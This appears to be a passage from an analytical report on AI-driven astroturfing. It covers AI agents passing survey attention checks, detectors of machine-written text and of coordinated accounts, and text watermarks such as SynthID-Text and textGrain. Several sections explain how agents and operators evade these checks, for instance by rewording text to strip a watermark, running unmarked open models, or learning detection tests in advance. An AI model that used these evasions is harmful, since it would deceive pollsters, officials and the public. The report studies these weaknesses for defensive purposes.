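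*Blissful (A)Ignorance* found that participants formed much worse impressions of senders when they learned that AI had written the message, but did not suspect AI use when nobody mentioned it. Senders who admit to using a chatbot are therefore usually judged more harshly than those who keep quiet about it. The employers on Freelancer.com were warier, and gave less weight to tailored letters from everyone.

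People who expect suspicion may change how they write. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others did not. Judges compared their texts in pairs and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The warned writers may have edited more carefully or relied less on AI.

### The liar's dividend

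Suspicion can help people who have done something wrong dismiss real evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019, but politicians were already trying to use it. In 2017, for instance, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by talking about "fake photos".

Schiff and colleagues tested whether the tactic works in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched one of four real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Some responses said that nobody can know what is true any more, while others accused the politician's opponents of spreading lies. Both kinds raised support for the politician, including among people of the other party, and worked better than silence or an apology.

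Claims that a scandal was faked worked mainly against written reports. When participants saw the scandal on video, calling it a deepfake mostly failed, though blaming opponents helped in one experiment. Video may be less effective against such claims now, since convincing fakes have become much easier to make and more people have seen them.

It is less clear that fear of fakes explains the result. Calling the story misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial, but a plain denial can be plausible without deepfakes. Participants did not consistently become less likely to believe the scandal had happened, and some may have wanted a reason to keep supporting the politician. Their general trust in the media did not fall either. In another experiment, a fact-check could remove the politician's gain.

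Most complaints and comments are written, so it could be easy to dismiss genuine ones as the work of bots. A factory owner who gets 500 genuine letters about a polluted river can say that bots wrote them. An American who objects to a data centre because of electricity bills may have to explain that they are not behind one of the Chinese accounts that OpenAI found posting about the same issue.

### Machines that answer surveys

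Pollsters also depend on strangers' honesty, since many pay people to answer questions online and cannot see who is typing. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless people and simple bots. It also fitted its answers to each persona's education, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who had not finished high school.

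Between 10 and 52 fake answers, at five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 election, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). So few were needed partly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of one percentage point is 15 people, so 16 more answers can reverse it. A lead that small is well within the margin of error, and a careful reader would have called the race a tie with or without the fake answers.

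Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that it is much easier for an agent to complete one survey from a link it is given than to survive on a survey platform, where it would need an account with a credible history and would have to pass checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. But the objection is a good one, and it applies to influence operations too, because they need lasting accounts, which are harder to produce than text.

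Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. They put 12 detection tests into a survey and gave it to AI agents, to 211 people in person, and to respondents on seven platforms. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of the people who took the survey in person failed them. The researchers kept the five tests that worked best and counted anyone who failed at least one as a possible AI.

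| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

These samples are small, and people at home can fail by pasting in an answer they looked up. But the difference between 6% and 41% is far too large to be due to chance, so a pollster's choice of platform matters a lot. MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, though Zhang and colleagues do not link this to AI.

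Independent experts built six agents without seeing the tests, and the tests detected all six. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that they never detected. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues think such agents are probably uncommon.

That reasoning applies to people who want the payment, but someone who wants to change a poll's result can afford to lose money on each answer. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers in Westwood's example would cost $324, plus the cost of getting 52 accounts onto the platform. The main obstacles would be getting the accounts and learning the tests in advance, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests often.

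Real people who ask a chatbot for help with online surveys are a separate problem. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had submitted since December 2022. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but they used it on only 1% of all submissions, and that rate did not rise in more than three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

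The true rate could be higher, because many of these workers also used other AI services. It could be lower across Prolific as a whole, since all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. Some tasks can be more affected than others. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though this doesn't prove that they used AI.

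Researchers have barely reacted to AI-assisted submissions. They approved 99.6% of them for payment, about the same rate as for other submissions. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 that were AI-assisted even though the instructions clearly prohibited AI, and researchers had paid for all of them.

Online opt-in polls drew many bogus answers before AI agents could take them. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 Americans that was open to anyone who signed up. It found that 18% of respondents failed at least one trap question. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Only 1% gave a written answer that was probably machine-generated, although Pew may have missed subtler ones. Most of the bad answers in 2024 may therefore have come from people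 clicking through quickly for a reward. Polls that recruit people offline by random sampling, as Pew's regular panel does, generally avoid this problem.

Researchers who post an open survey link without a platform's protection may fare worst. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey, opened in September 2025, that the researchers expected about 60 people to answer. It received 32 responses in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

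### How curl dealt with a flood of reports

The best-documented case of an institution changing its rules is curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data over the internet. In April 2019, the project began paying people who reported security flaws. It paid more than $100,000 in all for 87 confirmed flaws, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. In an earlier count, *curl bug-bounty stats*, about 15% of 477 reports were genuine.

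By July 2025, the share of reports describing genuine vulnerabilities had fallen to about 5% for the year. Stenberg classed another 20% as machine-written junk in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The other three quarters had not turned out to be vulnerabilities either, though some may have pointed to ordinary bugs. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour each. With three people spending half an hour each, finding one genuine flaw takes 30 hours of work, compared with about 10 hours when 15% of reports are genuine.

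Stenberg first tried to discourage the senders. According to LWN, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. This cut the value of a success in the break-even formula to zero, so no success rate could make a junk report profitable.

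Reports fell at first, but by April curl was getting them at about double the 2025 rate, and most were now good. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that junk was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described genuine vulnerabilities, although almost every reporter now used AI. Ending the payments probably drove away some of the worst senders. But people from more than two dozen other software projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were at least as important.

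Better reports did not reduce curl's workload. The project received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025 and more than one a day by May 2026, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). If each report took an hour and a half of staff time, the weekly load would have risen from three hours to more than ten, even though finding each genuine flaw took a third as long. Detailed reports may well take more than an hour and a half to read.

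In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports, and Stenberg called the month the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since October 26, the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and only serious flaws in private. Stenberg explained in posts published alongside *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that the main maintainers were overloaded and that the project had to act to survive.

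curl restricted an open channel because of messages that were mostly honest and often useful. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanning software to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, so ignoring AI-assisted reports would have been risky. In the model of a recipient who can accept, check or ignore each message, checking each report was still worthwhile, but the team didn't have time to check them all. The restrictions partly harm curl's users, because someone who found a flaw in July had to wait until August to report it, and attackers can now read about minor flaws before the fix is released.

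### Who pays for the caution

New restrictions tend to hurt newcomers most. Most people who report a flaw to curl have never contacted the project before. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg said it would be useful to set conditions for submitting reports, such as a minimum account age. That would stop banned senders from coming back the next day, but it would also turn away a skilled newcomer with one important discovery.

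People who write in a second language may find it harder to satisfy a suspicious reader. Stenberg now advises reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it. This test is reasonable for most people, but less so for a good programmer with poor English who understands the flaw and wants a chatbot's help to explain it. If they use one, the fluent result may look suspicious to a reader who knows how they normally write.

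People wrongly taken for bots also have no obvious way to prove they are human. Another message doesn't help much, since a machine could have written it. Giving a name and address might, but Mercer found that this can fail badly. Pew asked respondents to its 2024 survey for these details and could match only 36% of them to a commercial database of registered voters, so a pollster who used this as a filter would have thrown out almost two thirds of the sample. Many of the unmatched were genuine respondents who valued their privacy or had not registered to vote. Meanwhile, some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly somebody else. In the full sample, 7% of respondents said yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, a strong sign that they were not reading them. Among those who passed the filter, the share was 12%.

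## Detecting machine-written text and coordinated accounts

Most readers cannot tell which letters, reviews or essays a machine wrote, so some institutions use detection software. The software scores each text and flags it as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold protects more human writers from false accusations but leaves more AI text undetected.

Some detectors are statistical tests of how predictable a text is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so another language model usually finds their text easy to predict. The standard measure is perplexity. If a model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, each based on the words before it, then

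perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the text has a perplexity of 10. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but a person's formal letter may also be predictable, and an AI text on an odd subject may be unpredictable. A test called Binoculars partly corrects for this by comparing the text's perplexity with how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are under another model.

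Other detectors are trained classifiers. Developers give a neural network many examples of human and AI text, and it learns to separate them by whatever features differ, including accidental ones. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) trained classifiers on Kazakh texts in which the AI passages tended to be shorter than the human ones. One classifier wrongly flagged 8% of full-length human passages as AI-written, but 24% of the same passages when they were cut to 50 words.

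### Accuracy on essays, short posts and other languages

The best commercial detectors do well on long English texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Even with no errors on 495 passages, a detector's true rate of false flags could be up to about 0.6%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that current models wrote from a simple request. When the models imitated an author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

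Online comments are usually short, which gives a detector less text to analyze. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on reviews and blog posts of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human-written texts in any category and missed at most 7% of the AI-generated ones, while GPTZero missed up to 20%. Originality.ai did not score some texts because they were too short. Some of these categories contained only 30 human-written texts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

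Posts that imitate real social media users are harder still to detect. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had language models imitate Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI post higher than a random human one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Five existing methods scored between 0.60 and 0.70. Classifiers trained on the imitations reached 0.97 on similar posts, but only about 0.72 on posts by real AI-run accounts.

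Zhou and Zhan (2026) found in *CrisisFake* that several detectors did no better than guessing on short posts about disasters, scoring 0.40 to 0.52. Training a detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.82, but much of the improvement came from superficial differences. A classifier using only seven features, such as length, punctuation and hashtags, scored 0.78 at telling original human posts from factual AI ones. When the researchers evened out such features, the trained detector's score on the same task fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

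Neither of these studies reports results for the commercial detectors that did well in Epoch's test, and those detectors might do better. But an operator can also adapt a model privately, so that detector developers have no examples of its writing. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) found in *When Detection Fails* that short posts became much harder to detect in that case.

Detection in languages other than English depends heavily on the training examples. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight widely used languages. The best trained classifiers had an average F1 score of about 95%, compared with 70% for the best statistical test. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine-written texts that are caught. After software paraphrased the texts, even the best classifiers scored below 80%.

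Speakers of smaller languages may have to rely on worse tools. Ozaman ran five free detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT existed. One flagged 81% of them as AI-written. Another flagged 26% of full-length passages and 88% of 50-word excerpts. If AI had written 5% of submissions, 93% of those the second detector flagged would be human-written. Ozaman's own detector, built for Kazakh, flagged only 0.9% of human passages. It caught 85% of text from models it had trained on, but only 61% from models developed in Kazakhstan.

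### Why AI authorship is the wrong target

Even an accurate detector of AI text can't show an official which comments are fake, because real people also use AI to write. Suppose a city receives 10,000 comments on a housing plan. Of these, 500 are fakes written by AI and 9,500 come from real residents, 3,000 of whom used AI to help with the writing. A detector that flags 90% of AI-written or AI-assisted comments and 1% of the rest would flag 450 fakes and 2,765 comments from real residents.

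| Comments | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes written by AI | 500 | 450 |
| Genuine, written with AI help | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Genuine, written without AI | 6,500 | 65 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,215 |

Only 450 of the 3,215 flags, or 14%, fall on fake comments. The other 2,765 fall on real residents, almost three in ten of those who wrote. A better detector would barely help, because even one that identified AI text perfectly would flag all 3,000 AI-assisted comments from real residents along with the 500 fakes, and still only 14% of its flags would fall on fakes.

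Distinguishing text that AI wrote from text that AI only polished would help. If the detector flagged only 10% of the 3,000 assisted comments, 55% of its flags would be right. But this distinction is difficult to make in short texts. When Wu and colleagues added human text refined by AI as a third category, the best classifier scored 97% on texts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only 66% on texts of 64. Even then, a real resident's letter would look fake if the resident gave a chatbot the facts and let it write the whole letter.

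Knowing whether a person or a language model wrote a message does not establish whether it is true. Zhou and Zhan point out that a disaster victim may use a language model to translate a message, while a person can post a false rumour without one. An emergency service that discarded machine-written text could ignore the victim and act on the rumour.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how much AI text a large collection contains, because analysts can correct for known error rates. In the example, the detector flags 32.15% of comments. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the 90% detection rate and the 1% false-alarm rate gives 35%, the true share of comments written by or with AI. This correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set a detector's threshold to flag 1%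 of human text on benchmarks, but the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only control pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The study counted every flag on those pages as an error, which somewhat overstates the false-alarm rates.

### How software finds coordinated accounts

An official worried about synthetic consensus needs to know whether one operator runs many accounts. Software can look for evidence of this in the accounts' behavior, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote their posts.

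It starts by recording each account's actions, such as posts, reposts and links, with the time of each. It then measures how similar every pair of accounts is. Busy accounts will have many things in common by accident, so the measure has to allow for volume. One way is to count the matching posts, *c*, and divide by the accounts' total numbers of posts, *n*₁ and *n*₂, as follows:

similarity = *c* / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂).

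Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 40 matches score 0.02, while two campaign channels with 50 posts each and 10 matches score 0.2.

The software then links the most similar accounts in a network and looks for tightly connected groups. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes data from the 2019 British election in which researchers kept only the top 1% of similarity scores. A cutoff like this always picks out some accounts, even if nobody is coordinating, so investigators also need to test whether the similarity is greater than chance would produce.

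If two accounts each post in 20 of the 720 two-minute periods in a day, chosen independently and at random, they will both post in the same period about 0.56 times on average (20 × 20 / 720). Ten shared periods would therefore be very unlikely to occur by chance. But two football fans might share ten periods because they both post after every goal. A fairer test compares suspects with ordinary users who discuss the same subject. For this reason, the data on state-backed campaigns that Di Marco and colleagues use include a control group of people who posted the same hashtags at around the same time.

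### Which traces survive varied wording

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested these methods on campaigns they had invented, so they knew which channels belonged to each one. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added groups of 5 to 20 fictional channels to the data without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote the fictional channels' posts, which mixed ordinary news with a shared false story. The table gives AUC scores for finding the fictional channels.

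| What the method compares | If the campaign leaves this trace | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than chance |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

Varying the wording of posts removes identical text as a sign of coordination, but shared links and posting times remain unless the operator changes those too. The posts also still share a meaning, because a campaign has to keep making its point. A method that compared the meaning of posts found every campaign that repeated its story often, with a score of 1.00, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

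Quieter campaigns with vaguer stories were much harder to find. The method still scored 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Some ordinary channels resembled each other more than the campaign's channels did.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a full simulation in which a language model generated the ordinary channels as well. Every detection method failed in it, because the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones. This is partly a reason for caution about testing detectors in simulations. But if many real people start writing with the same few models, their posts could also become more alike, which would make campaigns harder to detect.

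### Patterns of behaviour

Detection can also use an account's behaviour instead of its text. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) examined 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. It recorded whether each user started threads, commented on them or replied to other comments, and how users acted after different kinds of response. A classifier using only these patterns had an F1 score of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one using the text.

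The difference was much larger for new accounts. When an account had taken only three actions, detection scored 91.4% using behaviour and 74.2% using text. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers tended to reply to existing discussions. Early detection is valuable because most people who see a post see it within hours of its posting.

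But these accounts date from 2015 to 2018, before AI agents made replying easy, so a lack of replies may not reveal a newer operation. The method also works less well on accounts with a genuine past. In simulated cases where an operator took over an account halfway through its history, detection based on behaviour did no better than detection based on text, at about 86% each.

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne et al. (2026) measured how much an account's habits change. They recorded each account's actions, such as posts and reposts, as a string of letters, with a different letter for each type of action. A second string recorded the content, such as links or images. They split the strings wherever the account had paused for more than an hour and measured how much each session differed from the next. Ordinary people changed moderately.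 Some bots hardly changed, and others changed abruptly, perhaps because an operator had given them a new purpose.

This method had an average F1 score of 0.88 across 32 influence campaigns on Twitter, compared with 0.53 for methods based on shared reposts, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.76 for synchronised activity. On a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT, it scored 0.94, but the methods based on shared reposts and synchronised activity each scored 0.99. These simpler methods were enough because the bots kept promoting one another's posts, even though they varied their text.

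These scores would be lower in ordinary use. The tests held out one account at a time and trained the method on the others, so they measure how well it finds more members of a known campaign, not how well it finds a new campaign. Campaign accounts also made up half of the accounts in each test. If only 100 of 10,000 accounts belonged to a campaign, and the method misjudged 12% of campaign accounts and 12% of ordinary ones, it would flag 88 campaign accounts and 1,188 ordinary ones, so about 7% of its flags would be right.

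### Crude campaigns are still common

Simple methods still detect a lot of coordinated activity. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classified as Japanese, and looked for accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

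The 734,173 accounts identified as coordinated published about 495 million posts. The typical account was active for less than two days. Much of the content consisted of offers of easy money, good wishes and meaningless fragments. Political claims made up 0.038% of posts, or about 190,000. On posts with at least 1,000 reactions, most of the reactions came from other coordinated accounts.

X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the method but does not prove that it is accurate, because X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts and may have used similar rules. The study shows that the volume of crude commercial spam was still enormous in 2026, but the method misses campaigns that reword their posts, so it does not measure how common better-disguised campaigns were.

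### Missing answers and shrinking access to data

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign. Usually only the operator knows for certain. Platforms have better evidence than outsiders, such as internet addresses and device identifiers, but they publish little of it. Researchers therefore tend to rely on lists of accounts that platforms have removed. A detector trained on such a list may learn to find only the kinds of campaigns that platforms already catch.

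The lists are also old and incomplete. Reddit's list had 944 accounts, but 797 had no visible activity left when researchers collected the data, and others had done too little to analyse. Schneider and colleagues' method consistently missed three of the remaining 99. Those three may have been employees' private accounts or Reddit's mistakes, and outsiders cannot find out which. Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes.

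Trokhymovych and colleagues note that platforms increasingly restrict access to account information other than the text of posts, including ordinary activity data. This leads outside researchers to rely more on the text, which a language model can vary most easily. The restrictions also make it harder to check a platform's claims about how many fake accounts it has found. Invented campaigns, like those in the Telegram study, let researchers check detection results against known answers, but only for the kinds of campaign they think of.

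### When a real movement looks like a campaign

Coordinated accounts act in unusually similar ways. Their behaviour is inauthentic only if they also deceive people, for example about who runs them. Di Marco and colleagues stress that the accounts identified in the British election data were coordinated, but the data could not show whether they were fake. Real party members also post the same slogan on the same evening, and strangers share the same joke or react to the same news.

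False positives can fall mainly on particular political groups. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based method to find 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, it also flagged 17% of ordinary channels. Among ordinary channels, it flagged 27% of those aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian ones, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are unreliable. Channels that repeated the same news sources were most at risk of being wrongly flagged, although this repetition is not in itself deceptive.

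A successful campaign makes the problem worse. In the full simulation, some ordinary channels repeated the false story in their own words, and the software flagged many of them as members of the campaign. On a real platform, these could be people who sincerely believed the story. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend checking error rates separately for each community and having a person review any flag before a platform acts on it. But a reviewer who sees 500 similar posts may not be able to tell from the posts alone whether they come from 500 union members or one operator.

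## Marking content with its origin

With provenance marking, the tool that makes the content also adds information about how it was made. This can be a signed record attached to the file or a pattern in the content itself, called a watermark. Without this information, detection software has to guess a text's origin from the finished words.

### Signed records

Signed records usually follow C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera, editing program or image generator saves a file, it adds a note recording which tool made the file and what it did. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the picture changes, and signs the note and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If somebody later removes a person from the picture, the hash no longer matches and the checking software reports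 a change. An honest editor can add a new signed entry for each change, so the file keeps a history of its edits.

The signature shows who vouches for the record, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture is honest, since a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene. The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI warns that uploading a file, converting it to another format, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove or break the record, so a file without one may have come from anywhere.

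Pasting text into a comment box copies the words but not the file or its record of origin, so a company that wants to mark a comment has to put the mark in the wording itself.

### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model scores every possible next token. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then raises the scores of the green ones. The division changes at every step, so no token is always green.

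Suppose the model is equally likely to call the sky "grey" or "overcast", and only "grey" is green. Adding 2 to the scores of green words multiplies the odds of "grey" by e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red word is 1,000 times as likely as the green alternative, the same boost raises the green word's probability only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore has little effect where only one word is right, as in a sum, a quotation or much computer code.

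The detector uses the key to reconstruct each division and counts the green tokens. It then computes

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number that are green and *g* the green share expected by chance. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. If *g* is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 130, *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text has only about 3 chances in 100,000 of scoring above 4, according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

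A 20-token post with the same share of green tokens has 13, where chance would give ten. Its *z* is only 3/2.24, or about 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked posts would have at least as many green tokens. At a fixed green share, *z* grows with the square root of length, so a text that is 65% green needs about 178 tokens, or roughly 130 words, to reach a *z* of 4. A 20-token post would need 19 green tokens to reach the same score.

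An investigator could pool an account's posts to get enough text to test. Ten 20-token posts contain as much text as one 200-token letter, and 130 green tokens across the posts would be about as strong evidence as 130 in the letter. This would suggest that a particular company's model wrote most of the posts, but it wouldn't show whether the same operator runs other accounts.

Editing weakens the mark. If each division of the vocabulary depends on the preceding token, replacing one token randomises both its own colour and the next token's. Changing 50 scattered tokens in the 200-token example would randomise about 100. The expected number of green tokens would fall from 130 to 115, and *z* from 4.2 to 2.1.

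### Who marks text, and how often detectors find it

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text marks text without changing the model's scores. At each step, it draws several candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities and gives each a number computed from the key and the preceding tokens. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins, and the winner becomes the next token. Marked text therefore has higher numbers on average than unmarked text, which a detector with the key can measure.

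Google built a text watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and believed this was the first large-scale deployment of one, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of the same method (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that mark their text wherever the company offers them, although six may not do so reliably under some settings.

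OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. The company said it would mark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the European Union and let business customers elsewhere turn the mark on (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). textGrain's first author explained the idea to China Science Daily using a sentence about the weather (Fan, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half cut it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but a detector that knows the key can check whether the text favors the words that key makes more likely.

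In December 2026, the French company Mistral published another method in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The table shows how often detectors found each mark in unedited text.

| Watermark and tester | Length in tokens | Target rate of false positives | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text on two open models, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| The same | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
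| textGrain on psychology texts, tested by OpenAI | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| The same | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| Keyrings, tested by Mistral | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

These results can't be ranked fairly, because the testers used different models and texts, and two were testing their own products. The SynthID-Text figures come from *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), which used a simple detector that may do worse than a trained one. That detector did barely better than chance on computer code.

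Differences in the target false positive rate also matter. Regulations.gov publishes roughly 1.5 million comments a year. If all of them were unmarked, a detector would wrongly flag 15,000 at a 1% rate and 1,500 at a 0.1% rate.

Nemecek and colleagues tested open models because outsiders cannot compare marked and unmarked text from Gemini or Claude. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's mark without the key by repeatedly asking a model to write a number and then choose one of four words, such as types of fruit. A watermark should bias the choice in a way that depends on the number.

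Ten versions of this test found no mark in a model that Anthropic says it watermarks. A redesigned version found a tilt in that model and none in two others that were presumably unmarked at the time. But the marked model had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. When Anthropic later marked the other two models, one of them developed a tilt of the same size. The tilt therefore probably comes from the watermark, but the main evidence that a company's text is watermarked is still the company's own statement.

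All of these methods work poorly on edited text. According to Fan, OpenAI's detector detected 92% of marked 400-token texts before editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after synonyms replaced 25%. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that hardly any marks survived rewording in a small test of three other methods.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that some other designs cope better with editing. In a text of *n* tokens, let *n*^(−*p*) be the share of tokens that still carry the mark, and *n*^(−*q*) the chance that the model picks something other than its favourite token. As texts get longer, a detector can find textGrain in its basic form only if

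*p* + *q* < 1/2,

whereas for the kind of watermark that Mistral uses, the condition is

2*p* + *q* < 1.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the model picks a token other than its most likely one 10% of the time. About 10% of the tokens must keep the watermark for one detector design to find it, compared with about 3% for the other. These figures ignore constant factors, so they illustrate the difference between the designs and are not practical limits.

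### Why marks reveal little about astroturfing

Most astroturfing consists of short comments, where watermarks are weakest. For longer texts, an operator can have a second model reword them to remove the watermark, which costs about as little as generating them did. Honest people who use a model have no reason to do this, so the watermarks that survive will tend to be on their messages.

Operators can also use an open model, as the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns of 2026 reportedly did. The software that picks each token adds the watermark, so someone who runs the model on private hardware can leave it out. Researchers have found ways to train a watermark into the model itself, but an operator could still choose a model without one.

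Marking the output of language models would not cover campaigns that use text written without one, such as the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 and the articles that the International Burke Institute copied from real scholars.

A mark, like a flag from detection software, does not show that the sender is deceiving anyone. According to Anthropic, a text that Claude has only proofread will carry little or no mark, but a translation carries one throughout, because Claude chose every word. An immigrant who describes a damp flat in Portuguese and has Claude translate the letter would send the housing office a heavily marked text. In 2024, OpenAI raised a similar worry about people who use ChatGPT to improve their English (The Decoder, 2024). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that companies could have the same problem with press releases that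 their staff wrote and Claude translated.

The housing officer probably could not check the letter anyway. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, the media, fact-checkers and certain other organisations, and OpenAI offers its own to approved researchers and expert groups. Each detector recognises only its own company's mark. Checking a letter against every major model would require access to several detectors, and would still not rule out that a model that leaves no mark wrote it.

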